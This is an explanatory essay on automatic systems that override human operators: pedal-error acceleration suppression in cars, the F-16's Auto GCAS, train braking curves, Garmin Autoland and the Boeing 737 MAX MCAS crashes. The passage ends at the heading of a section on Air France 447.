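Japan's new-car assessment programme considered testing how systems handle pedal errors in moving cars. MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置［走行中］シナリオの試験・評価方法の策定について* reports that such errors occur across a wide range of speeds and appear to be costly to society, but the experts advised against starting the test in 2027. With an obstacle in the test, they could not tell whether the pedal-error system or automatic emergency braking had prevented the collision. Without one, the system would have to recognise the error from the pedal alone, and they concluded that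 the way a driver presses the accelerator does not reliably show whether the press is deliberate. They proposed that the programme instead publish how each manufacturer's system decides to intervene and at what speeds it does so.

UN Regulation 175 avoids much of this difficulty by requiring action only when the driver presses the pedal fully, an obstacle is very close, and the car is standing or creeping. Each condition rules out many deliberate presses, but also lets more mistaken ones through. The regulation also allows a partial response. A car can pass the standing test by reducing its speed enough, so a manufacturer could leave the driver some power to move out of a tight space.

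When the system wrongly blocks the accelerator in a car park, it usually delays the driver by only a few seconds, because the car can safely stay where it is. But a driver stuck on a railway crossing between lowered barriers may need to break through one, and the car's sensors may not distinguish the barrier from any other obstacle. The system would then keep the car in the train's path. Such cases must be very rare compared with parking errors, but the harm could be much greater.

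The off switch is only a partial answer, because a driver in an emergency may not have time to find it, but it lets drivers decide in advance whether to accept the risk. The Japanese experts noted that people who turn on today's systems know they may sometimes suppress acceleration the driver wants. Some systems can work with a dedicated key, which would let one member of a household use the protection without imposing it on everyone who drives the car. Compulsory fitting weakens the argument from consent, since most drivers will get the system with the car and may never think about how it works. But any consent has to come in advance, because a driver who has just pressed the wrong pedal cannot meaningfully give it in the second before the crash.

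### Towards a global rule

The United States and Canada do not take part in the agreement behind UN Regulation 175. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a draft UN GTR on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error* records that they joined Germany, Japan and South Korea in asking for permission to develop a global technical regulation. The group working on it first met in November 2025. It has been considering whether to require intervention in more situations, and whether to amend Regulation 175 so that the two rules don't diverge. The UN working party that oversees the group also discussed whether to start with the existing requirements and extend them later.

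South Korea is investigating whether measuring how fast drivers press the pedal could help identify more errors. Its vehicle research institute, KATRI, presented an analysis of Korean cases early in 2026. By May it was studying recorder data from nine crashes in which manufacturers had found no vehicle defect, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ACPE* (2026). The manufacturers have an interest in that finding, so an independent check would make the sample more convincing. The recorders also take only ten readings a second, too few to show in detail a press that may last only a quarter of a second. KATRI planned a second study of how quickly people press the pedals in normal driving, and had begun collecting data from older drivers, but did not expect to present results in 2026.

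Without that second study, it is hard to estimate how many deliberate presses a speed threshold would block. South Korea has nevertheless adopted one for retrofit devices. Financial News' *Certification Standards for Pedal Misapplication Prevention Devices Take Effect on August 27* (2026) reports that the standards, which took effect in August 2026, define a pedal error as a press to at least 90% of the accelerator's travel within 0.25 seconds. The device must then reduce the car's speed by at least 30% if the car is standing or travelling at up to 30 km/h, and give a visible and an audible warning.

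That speed range covers many errors that the UN tests leave out. But the reported definition depends only on the pedal, which the Japanese experts considered insufficient. It could include a driver who stamps on the accelerator to clear a junction, and it would miss one who presses the wrong pedal gradually. South Korea plans to make systems in line with international standards compulsory in new cars. Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Pedal Misoperation Prevention Devices for New Cars Starting in 2029* describes a proposal that would begin with passenger cars in January 2029.

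Canada planned to test three more cars in August and September 2026, a Honda Passport, a Subaru Solterra and a Toyota Prius, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The researchers would vary the distance, speed, direction, type of obstacle and how fast they pressed the pedal. They would also press it with no obstacle present. These tests could show where each system starts to intervene and what evidence it needs. Japan planned similar tests of a Suzuki Swift and a Daihatsu Move in October and November.

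Unwanted interventions need their own tests, because a car that cut the power at every hard press would do well in a test that contained only mistakes. In July 2026 Canada told the group that it still had to define these procedures, which would try to provoke unwanted interventions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. At its September meeting the group discussed unwanted interventions at intersections and railway crossings, GlobalAutoRegs reports. It scheduled another meeting for November and planned to meet in Tokyo in January or February 2027, by which time Japan expected to have a summary of its test results.

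## The F-16 system that pulls up when the pilot does not

A car that wrongly cuts its engine power in a car park can usually stay where it is, but an aircraft diving towards the ground has to be flown out of the dive, so blocking the pilot's input is not enough. In late 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over the controls and pulls up only in the last second or two before a crash becomes unavoidable. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL).

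### Pilots who cannot respond to a warning

Accident investigators use the term "controlled flight into terrain" for crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground or the sea. When this happens in a fighter, the pilot is often unconscious, disoriented or absorbed in another task. A hard turn can drain blood from the brain and make the pilot pass out. In cloud, the inner ear can make a pilot who is diving upside down feel level. A pilot searching for an opponent in a practice dogfight may not notice that the nose has dropped.

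A warning is no use to an unconscious pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016, in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity (9 g). The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice called "altitude, altitude" and the instructor, in another jet, shouted "two recover" three times. Around the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, cite research in which pilots who blacked out in this way were incapacitated for 28 seconds in total. At the rate the F-16 was falling, it would have dropped 25,000 feet in that time.

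According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the student woke to the instructor's voice, was confused for about a second, saw the ground approaching and began to pull up. By then the system had already started the recovery.

Disoriented pilots are still awake, and the F-16 has a button they can press to start an automatic recovery. But The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) points out that pilots can use it only if they realise they are disoriented. Pilots who don't realise this act on a wrong picture of the situation, as with other mistakes.

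The US Air Force had 34 such accidents in F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, according to a test engineer quoted in DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012). AFRL and Lockheed Martin both attribute 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to this type of accident. AFRL has also attributed roughly half of F-16 losses to ground collisions, but Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* and Weber's AFRL article *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) give 26% of "aircraft losses". The lower figure may cover more types of aircraft or a different period.

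The technology existed long before the Air Force adopted it. Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that it worked by the early 1990s, but that the Air Force halted the programme because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that the analysis had counted accidents but left out the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. After adding the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. Mapes, who was by then arguing for the system, also calculated that each dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 worth of aircraft, and he persuaded the Air Force.

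### From terrain map to pull-up

Auto GCAS repeats the same calculation throughout the flight:

1. It finds the aircraft's position by GPS and other navigation sensors, and looks up the height of the surrounding ground in a stored digital map.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now.
3. It compares that path with the terrain, raised by a safety buffer.
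4. If the path stays clear, it leaves the pilot in control and repeats the calculation.
5. If the path touches the raised terrain, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g.
6. Once the aircraft is on a course that clears the ground, it returns control to the pilot.

The second step matters most because an F-16 attacking a ground target may point straight at the ground for several seconds. A system that checked only the current path would intervene on every such attack. By predicting the recovery, the computer can leave the dive alone as long as the aircraft can still pull out.

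Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second (about 390 knots). A 5 g recovery at constant speed would take roughly 290 metres of height, ignoring the time needed to roll upright and build up the pull. A 2 g recovery would take more than 1,000 metres, so it would have to begin much sooner. The height needed grows with the square of the speed, so at twice the speed the 5 g recovery would take nearly 1,200 metres.

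The F-16 always uses the same manoeuvre. In some terrain a turn might be a better escape, but Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, and pilots find it easier to understand. The F-22 uses a simpler trigger. The pilot sets a minimum altitude, and the software treats it as the ground regardless of the terrain.

### Why it acts so late

The developers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks last, so when the requirements conflict, the designers prefer a missed intervention to a harmful or intrusive one.

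"Do no harm" rules out any recovery that would injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or put it out of control. Auto GCAS therefore stays inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, when the wing is close to losing lift, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a faulty navigation unit, which could cause the aircraft to roll upside down and pull into the ground. Monitoring software checks for missing signals and implausible values to prevent takeovers based on false data, like those on the Boeing 737 MAX.

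The system delays its pull-up to avoid interfering with the pilot. Fighter pilots have to fly low, attack ground targets and manoeuvre hard near the ground, and a system that acted early would keep taking control from them. To find out how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The pilots then rated the timing and their own anxiety.

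The researchers measured timing as "time available", where zero means that a recovery started at that moment would just scrape the ground. From the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds. They did not consider a takeover with less time available to be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In the 45-degree dive above, the aircraft descends about 210 metres in 1.5 seconds.

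Altunkaya and Özkol state the same idea as a condition on the flight path. If *h*(*t*) is the aircraft's height and *g*(*t*) the height of the ground below it, the smallest value of *h*(*t*) − *g*(*t*) during the recovery should equal the safety buffer exactly, and the controls must reach their permitted maximum. If a recovery leaves more room than the buffer, it began too early or could have been sharper.

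The delay also deals with the problem of telling a deliberate action from a mistaken one, which the pedal-error systems in cars have not solved. Early in a steep dive, a pilot making an attack and a pilot who has passed out may be following the same path. But hardly any conscious, well-oriented pilot would still be diving a second and a half from the point of no return, so Auto GCAS doesn't need to measure the pilot's state.

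Because the system acts so late, there is no time for a second attempt or for asking the pilot to confirm anything. Any error in the terrain map or the predicted path directly reduces the safety buffer. A general rule based on time to accident would have to allow for both these errors and the lack of time.

### Override and trust

Pilots can interrupt a recovery at any moment, start one themselves or switch the system off. For low flying, they can also switch from the normal mode to one with smaller buffers, which reduces unwanted pull-ups but gives less protection. Letting pilots override the system does little harm when they are unconscious, since they won't use the override, but it is riskier when they are disoriented, because the correct manoeuvre may feel wrong to them.

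The developers had good reason to worry about unwanted pull-ups, because pilots' trust depended heavily on keeping false alarms very rare. In research on pilots' attitudes during development, summarised by Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot predicted that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots turn the system off. Pilots trusted the system more because they could turn it off, and because its manoeuvre, rolling level and pulling up, is the one they learn to do themselves. Test pilots also trusted it more when they knew it was 98% reliable.

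These findings are based on what pilots said, and many of them were test pilots who knew the system unusually well. Records of how often squadron pilots switch the system off or choose the smaller buffers would be better evidence of trust.

### Tests, saves and the people who count them

Shapiro reports that AFRL's test programme, which ended in 2010, produced 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. DefenceTalk gives more than 2,000 recoveries for the same project, perhaps including those that pilots started with the button. With no failures in 1,670 attempts, the true failure rate under the test conditions was probably below 0.2%. The tests show that the recovery works once it begins. But test pilots set up those dives deliberately, so the tests provide much less evidence of how often the system would misjudge a situation in ordinary service.

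The latest count comes from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. In December 2026 the head of its Israeli division said the system had saved 12 F-16s and at least 13 pilots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The company's undated web page gives the same numbers, so they may be out of date. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and an earlier AFRL article, written after a save in July 2020, gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. In 2012 the Air Force projected that the system would save 14 F-16s and ten people over the rest of the fleet's life, so it has already saved more people than projected.

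Deciding what counts as a save takes some judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three incidents with F-22s as saves, while Lockheed Martin counted only one of them. Both counted the incident in June 2020, when a disoriented pilot banked to 135 degrees, leaving the aircraft partly upside down. The software took over at 13,520 feet and recovered the aircraft about 2,600 feet above the ground. In 2021 the software pulled another F-22 out of a dive over the Pacific after its pilot lost sight of a practice opponent.

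In the remaining incident, in 2016, the pilot pulled up after an alert, without the system taking over, and got as low as 1,430 feet above the Gulf of Mexico. When the alert sounded, the aircraft was at 1,540 feet and descending at 9,400 feet a minute. At that rate it was less than ten seconds from the water, so the warning may well have saved the pilot's life. The incident also shows that a warning can be enough for a disoriented pilot who can still respond.

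Lockheed Martin said its lower count followed an internal analysis by a Defense Department safety office. The company also lacked the F-22 data for its usual analysis. As the manufacturer, it has an interest in a high count, so its use of the stricter one is somewhat reassuring.

Counting a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. That judgement is easy when the pilot was unconscious, as in two incidents over Nevada in 2020 that Popular Science describes, and harder when the pilot might have noticed the danger a second later. Mapes's objection to accident counts without flying hours also applies to counts of saves. The strongest evidence would be a comparison of ground-collision rates per flying hour in aircraft with and without the system. Kevin Price, an AFRL specialist, has said that Auto GCAS "essentially solved" ground collisions for the F-16 models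 that first received it, but this is a developer's summary rather than a measured rate.

### Accidents it did not prevent

Two F-16 pilots died in ground or sea collisions in November and December 2014, when the Air Force had just begun installing Auto GCAS, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. One became disoriented over the Gulf of Mexico and the other on approach to a base in the Middle East. The system might not have prevented the second crash even if the aircraft had it, because it is required not to activate during landings, when ground close ahead is normal and a pull-up could itself be dangerous.

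AFRL states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions, but does not explain how it arrived at the figure. The system does not prevent collisions between aircraft, which account for about 24% of F-16 losses. AFRL has flight-tested a combined system designed to prevent both kinds of collision, but aircraft would need a fast, encrypted data link to exchange their positions, and AFRL had not found one suitable for service.

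### Other fighters and small aircraft

Auto GCAS was introduced on the F-35 in 2019. By 2022 nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As had it, compared with about two-thirds of its F-16s, according to the Safety Center. Lockheed Martin expects the system eventually to protect more than 3,200 F-35s. It cites an estimate by the F-35 programme office that the system will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's service life. Israel plans to install the system on its F-16s, and Aviation Week reports similar plans for the US Navy's Super Hornet and Growler jets.

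Small civilian aircraft are a harder case. Their certified autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, so they must begin a recovery sooner, which makes unwanted interventions more likely. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), note that pilots often ignore or disable existing terrain warnings because of false alarms. Their team flew an experimental version for 61 hours and found few unwanted interventions but critical deficiencies in the software. Letting the computer choose among several escape paths, rather than only pull up, reduced the force needed for a recovery.

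LeClair and colleagues accept that any such system might occasionally cause a crash. They argue that regulators should weigh this small risk against the crashes the system would prevent, as regulators already do for systems that keep airliners apart. To limit the damage from a fault, they propose that Auto GCAS send its commands through an independent autopilot, which would carry them out only at normal rates, however extreme the command.

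### When a train has to brake

A train protection system can use the same kind of trigger, with braking distance in place of the height needed to pull up. If a train is travelling at speed *v* and can slow down at a steady rate *a*, it needs a distance of

*d* = *v*² / 2*a*

to stop. At 40 metres per second (144 km/h) and 0.7 metres per second squared, that is 1,600 / 1.4, or about 1,140 metres. If the train is 2,000 metres from a red signal, the driver still has a choice. At 1,140 metres, only immediate full braking will stop it in time.

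The stopping distance shrinks as the train slows, to about 640 metres at 30 metres per second and 290 metres at 20. Plotting the highest safe speed at each distance gives a braking curve, and the computer applies the brakes if the train's speed reaches that curve. A driver who brakes normally stays below it, so the computer does not intervene. Like Auto GCAS, the computer does not need to determine whether the driver is asleep, distracted or mistaken about the signal.

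In practice, the system has to trigger the brakes earlier than the formula suggests. If the brakes take three seconds to act, the train covers another 120 metres. If wet rails reduce the deceleration to 0.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance rises to 1,600 metres. Designers can leave a generous margin for both, because a train that stops too soon is usually just late. The same margin in a fighter would rule out much of the low flying the aircraft is meant to do.

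### When the pilot stops responding

Emergency landing systems for small aircraft use a different trigger. Garmin's Emergency Autoland can fly to an airport and land if the pilot is incapacitated. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically. Waiting for a pilot to respond could be fatal in an F-16's dive, but an aircraft cruising on autopilot may have an hour or more of fuel left, so there is time to prompt the pilot and wait for an answer before taking over. If the pilot doesn't answer, that is fairly good evidence that they need help.

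The system's first use in a real emergency, in December 2025, was not quite the case its designers had in mind. According to AIN (2026), an aviation news outlet, the system engaged on a twin-engine turboprop when the cabin air became dangerously thin. Both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious. They could have flown the aircraft themselves, but they let the system continue because of cloud, mountains and ice, and it landed the aircraft near Denver.

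Thin air can make pilots pass out before they notice anything wrong, so it makes sense to act on cabin altitude without waiting for them to stop responding. But a cabin altitude sensor cannot detect whether the pilots have put on their masks. The takeover responded to a real danger, but the pilots were not incapacitated. Their decision to leave the automatic system on is similar to Bainbridge's suggestion that automatic help is most useful when workload is high.

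Garmin said the system "performed as expected", and AIN reports that many people saw the landing as proof that the technology works. The landing is good evidence that Autoland can land an aircraft in difficult conditions, but it did not test whether the system can recognise an unresponsive pilot. More cases may follow, since AIN's *Content Archive* (2026) reports that more than 2,000 aircraft have Autoland. In February 2026 the FAA approved it for the HondaJet Elite II, the first twin-engine jet to have it.

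## The Boeing 737 MAX: automatic control acting on a false reading

Auto GCAS stays off when its data look faulty, and it takes over only in the last second or two before a crash. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner had neither safeguard. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a false reading from one sensor triggered MCAS, which repeatedly trimmed the nose down while the pilots tried to hold it up. Both aircraft crashed within 15 minutes of takeoff, killing 346 people.

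### What MCAS was for

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. While designing it, Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already large. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added MCAS to counter the nose-up tendency, so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s.

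MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, by running the same motor that pilots use to "trim" the aircraft. Pilots raise and lower the nose with the control column, but holding the column against a steady force is tiring, so they use thumb switches to run the motor, which tilts the whole stabiliser until the force disappears.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS originally worked. It activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and either of the two angle-of-attack sensors read above a threshold. It then tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose, and tilted it back once the reading fell. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their thumb switches, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again.

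Activating again makes sense if the angle of attack really is too large. But when a sensor was stuck on a high value, lowering the nose could not bring the reading down, so each correction by the pilot led to another activation. MCAS also limited how far each activation could move the stabiliser, but not the total movement. On the Ethiopian flight, the first activation moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 0 is fully nose-down. If each activation moved it that far and the pilot reversed only half of each movement, the stabiliser would reach the end of the scale on the third activation.

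### Lion Air 610 and the flight before it

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX because of faults in the captain's speed and altitude displays. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error.

That evening a crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta. The captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, ran from takeoff to landing, about 96 minutes. The captain gave control to the first officer, then compared both pilots' displays with the standby instrument and found that the left-hand ones were wrong. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit pointed out that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser motor. When the captain reconnected it a few minutes later,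 the problem returned almost at once. The crew disconnected it again and trimmed with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

The captain reported the disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. An engineer flushed the air-pressure lines, which had nothing to do with the fault, and released the aircraft. The next crew took off in the morning, apparently unaware of the problem or how the previous crew had stopped it.

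On that flight, Lion Air 610, the stick shaker started as the nose lifted off the runway. When the flaps came up, the automatic trim ran for about ten seconds. The captain had the flaps extended again, which kept MCAS inactive, but a couple of minutes later they went back up without any recorded discussion. Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the captain countered it each time. Meanwhile the first officer looked for and then read the unreliable airspeed checklist, and air traffic controllers gave the crew one heading after another.

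The captain handed over control without ever mentioning the constant trimming. Bainbridge warned that good automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. The captain's good manual control seems to have hidden a fault from the first officer in the same way.

| Who moved the trim | For how long | Stabiliser position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (Position at handover) | | 5.4 units |
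| Automatic system | 8 seconds | 3.4 |
| First officer | 1 second | 3.5 |
| Automatic system, then first officer | 3 seconds, then 1 second | 2.9 |
| First officer | 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| Automatic system | 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| First officer | 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| Automatic system | 4 seconds | 0.3 |

The first officer pulled on the column with a force of up to 103 pounds (about 47 kg), but corrected the trim only briefly. The recording ended 66 seconds after the captain asked the first officer to take over. All 189 people on board died.

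### Ethiopian 302 and the cutout switches

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA told MAX pilots to respond to these symptoms by moving the cutout switches and leaving them there. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 moved the switches 38 seconds after MCAS first activated but still lost control.

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reconstructs the flight of 10 March 2019. Shortly after takeoff, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor showed about 15. MCAS activated as soon as the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. The captain pulled on the control column with about 90 pounds of force, then trimmed nose-up for only two seconds. During the second activation, he trimmed for nine seconds, and the first officer suggested using the cutout switches.

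The switches stopped MCAS, so its next command had no effect. But they also disconnected the pilots' thumb switches, leaving the crew only the hand wheel to correct the stabiliser, which was still at 2.3 units, far below its takeoff setting of 5.6. The first officer tried the wheel and within seconds reported that it wasn't working, probably because the aircraft was flying so fast that air loads on the tail made the wheel too heavy to turn.

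For about two and a half minutes the pilots pulled with an average force of 94 pounds. They then moved the switches back, apparently to regain electric trim, but used it for only two short nose-up inputs. Five seconds later MCAS ran again and moved the stabiliser to 1 unit. The recorders stopped 23 seconds after that activation began, and all 157 people on board died.

The override worked only if the crew trimmed the aircraft before using the switches. A switch that disabled only MCAS would have let the crew easily reverse its trim changes afterwards.

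### A safety test without the alarms

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. It rated this failure "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", so MCAS had to meet less demanding safety requirements. The rating depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it with the normal controls, retrim immediately and follow a memorised procedure, all without exceptional skill or strength. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions.

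Boeing also had pilots assess the failure in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly instead of feeding MCAS a false reading. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and saw the nose drop, but did not experience the stick shaker or the warnings about disagreeing speeds and altitudes that the same faulty sensor would cause. Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, told the Daily Herald that the actual scenario "never got evaluated in the simulator".

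On the accident flights, the alerts indicated different problems. For more than two minutes, the Ethiopian crew had both a stick shaker warning that they were about to stall and a clacker warning that they were flying too fast. There were separate checklists for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitude readings and a runaway stabiliser, but only the runaway stabiliser checklist would have stopped MCAS. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a runaway by its continuous movement, but MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts and stopped whenever they trimmed against it. The 737 also has a speed trim system that can move the stabiliser automatically. After the flight from Denpasar, the captain reported that this system had been running in the wrong direction.

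The Lion Air crew did not receive the alert that would have best explained the other symptoms. Boeing intended every MAX to warn pilots when the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error limited the warning to aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen. The crew's manuals and training also did not mention MCAS.

On both accident flights, the captain used the thumb switches only after the first automatic movement had finished, about 11 seconds after it started on the Lion Air flight and 14 on the Ethiopian one. Both captains may have been holding the column in the meantime, but Boeing had assumed that pilots would retrim immediately, and neither did. In AINonline's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between the assumptions and what the crews did.

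The NTSB recommended that when manufacturers assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly to a failure, they consider how every alert that could accompany the failure might affect that response. It wanted the FAA to apply this to the MAX and all other US-certified airliners, and to develop better methods of testing such assumptions. It also called for cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent.

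The FAA asked a panel of US and foreign regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to review its approval of the MAX's flight controls. The panel's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) urged the FAA to revisit its standards for how long pilots need to identify and respond to a problem. According to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*, the panel found that the certification process had not properly evaluated MCAS.

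A realistic test would start with the faulty sensor and reproduce all its effects in the cockpit. It would also need airline pilots who did not know MCAS would fail, since pilots who expect the failure will recognise it much sooner.

### What the redesign changed

Boeing said in 2019 that the new version of MCAS activates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree. The sensors differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and by up to 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so with this check, MCAS should have stayed off on both flights.

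The new MCAS can also activate only once in response to an erroneous reading. This prevents stabiliser movements from adding up when a pilot only partly reverses each one, as the Lion Air first officer did. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column. That helps a crew who do not think of trimming, or who disconnect the motor before they have finished trimming. These two limits matter most if both sensors are wrong in the same way, because comparing their readings would not reveal the error.

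The drawback is that MCAS will be unavailable whenever a sensor has failed, even if the angle of attack really is too large. This seems minor, since anyone would notice only if both happened at once. The Denpasar crew flew most of the way to Jakarta with the stabiliser motor disconnected, and so without MCAS. A missed intervention by MCAS was therefore much less dangerous than a false one, yet the original design allowed either sensor alone to trigger the system.

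Boeing also promised new manuals and pilot training. According to EASA's *B737 MAX Return to Service Report*, European regulators examined the entire flight control system, not just MCAS, and how pilots interact with it.

### How US rules have changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. It also ordered an expert review of the assumptions that manufacturers and the FAA make about how pilots will respond.

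In August 2024 the FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments, along with revised guidance. Under the rule, no single failure of an aircraft system may be able to cause a catastrophe. The rule might not have stopped the original MCAS design, even though one bad sensor could trigger the system. Boeing had rated that failure as major rather than catastrophic because it expected pilots to cope, and a stricter rule for catastrophic failures has no effect on a failure rated as less severe. The recommendations on testing pilots' responses are therefore at least as important as the limit on single failures.

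A further revision was still a proposal in 2026. The FAA's *Transport Airplane and Propulsion Certification Modernization*, published in June, would update various standards for airliners and their engines. The agency later extended the comment period. The FAA calls the proposal deregulatory and expects it to reduce certification costs, a different aim from making manufacturers prove their assumptions about pilots.

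### How much the crews contributed

According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the Ethiopian investigators attributed the crash to repeated nose-down commands that MCAS issued because of the false reading. US and French investigators agreed that MCAS played a central part but objected that the report neglected the crew. The NTSB (2023) said the report paid too little attention to human performance.

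France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, made a similar complaint. AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report* reports that the agency wanted five more contributing factors listed, including the crew's failure to follow the stall procedure. In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, the BEA says inadequate crew actions contributed to the accident, especially before MCAS first activated. Both agencies also suggested that Ethiopian Airlines had not properly trained its pilots in the response Boeing recommended after the Lion Air crash. Some people involved in the investigation go further and conclude that the pilots' performance played a greater role than the design, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

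Some evidence supports this criticism. With the stick shaker running, the captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, and it stayed on for only 32 seconds. The crew then retracted the flaps, which allowed MCAS to activate. They also left the engines near takeoff power for most of the flight, and the resulting speed probably made the hand wheel harder to turn. The first officer had only 361 hours of flying experience.

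The high power also shows how hard it is to separate the crew's performance from the design. A crew following the right procedure would probably have reduced power by hand, but the automation had stopped managing it without explicitly alerting the pilots. The flight management computer had detected that the left and right speeds disagreed and stopped sending valid commands to the autothrottle, which controls engine power. The only sign was a small label on the display that still read "ARM" when it would normally have changed to "N1".

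The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*), and one investigator told Malaysiakini that the accident might not have happened if any one of the nine had been absent. They criticised the design and certification of MCAS, but also found that the first officer had performed poorly in training and that the captain had not properly briefed the first officer before handing over control.

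The flight from Denpasar is the best evidence that a crew could cope with the failure. But that crew had a third pilot in the cockpit and a captain who knew that mechanics had just replaced the sensor, and they still took three activations to disconnect the motor. None of the three crews that faced the fault in flight responded as the safety assessment assumed. Better training might have saved either of the other two aircraft, but it would not have justified the assessment, which was supposed to cover ordinary crews performing below their best.

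The participants also have interests in the outcome. Ethiopia's government owns the airline, and both Boeing and the regulator that approved the aircraft are American. Even so, the NTSB's criticism of the Ethiopian report is consistent with its earlier criticism of Boeing. If investigators don't study why pilots missed or delayed the right response, designers will have little evidence the next time they need to predict how pilots will respond.

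### Exception handling for a takeover system

MCAS was designed to respond to one exception, an unusually large angle of attack, but it could not adequately handle another, a false reading from the sensor it relied on. The aircraft had the evidence needed to detect the problem, since other systems compared the left and right speeds and altitudes and showed the pilots that they disagreed. MCAS still used the left sensor alone. In Goodenough's terms, the aircraft reported the exception to the pilots but not to the program acting on the bad data.

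A limit on plausible values might have rejected the Ethiopian reading of 74 degrees, since an airliner in a normal climb doesn't fly at that angle of attack, but it could have missed the Lion Air sensor's smaller error. Comparing the sensors would have caught both errors. MCAS could also have checked whether its action was working. If the nose drops and the measured angle stays just as high, either the reading is false or something else is wrong with the aircraft, and pushing the nose down again is a poor response to both.

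Once a takeover system detects bad data, it needs a safe way to stop. Comparing two sensors can reveal that one is wrong but not which one, so the redesigned MCAS stays off when they disagree and leaves the flying to the pilots. This is reasonable because they can fly the MAX without it. Stopping is riskier when the automation has been flying the plane, as on Air France 447, whose autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic after its speed sensors iced up.

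## Air France 447: control handed back to the crew

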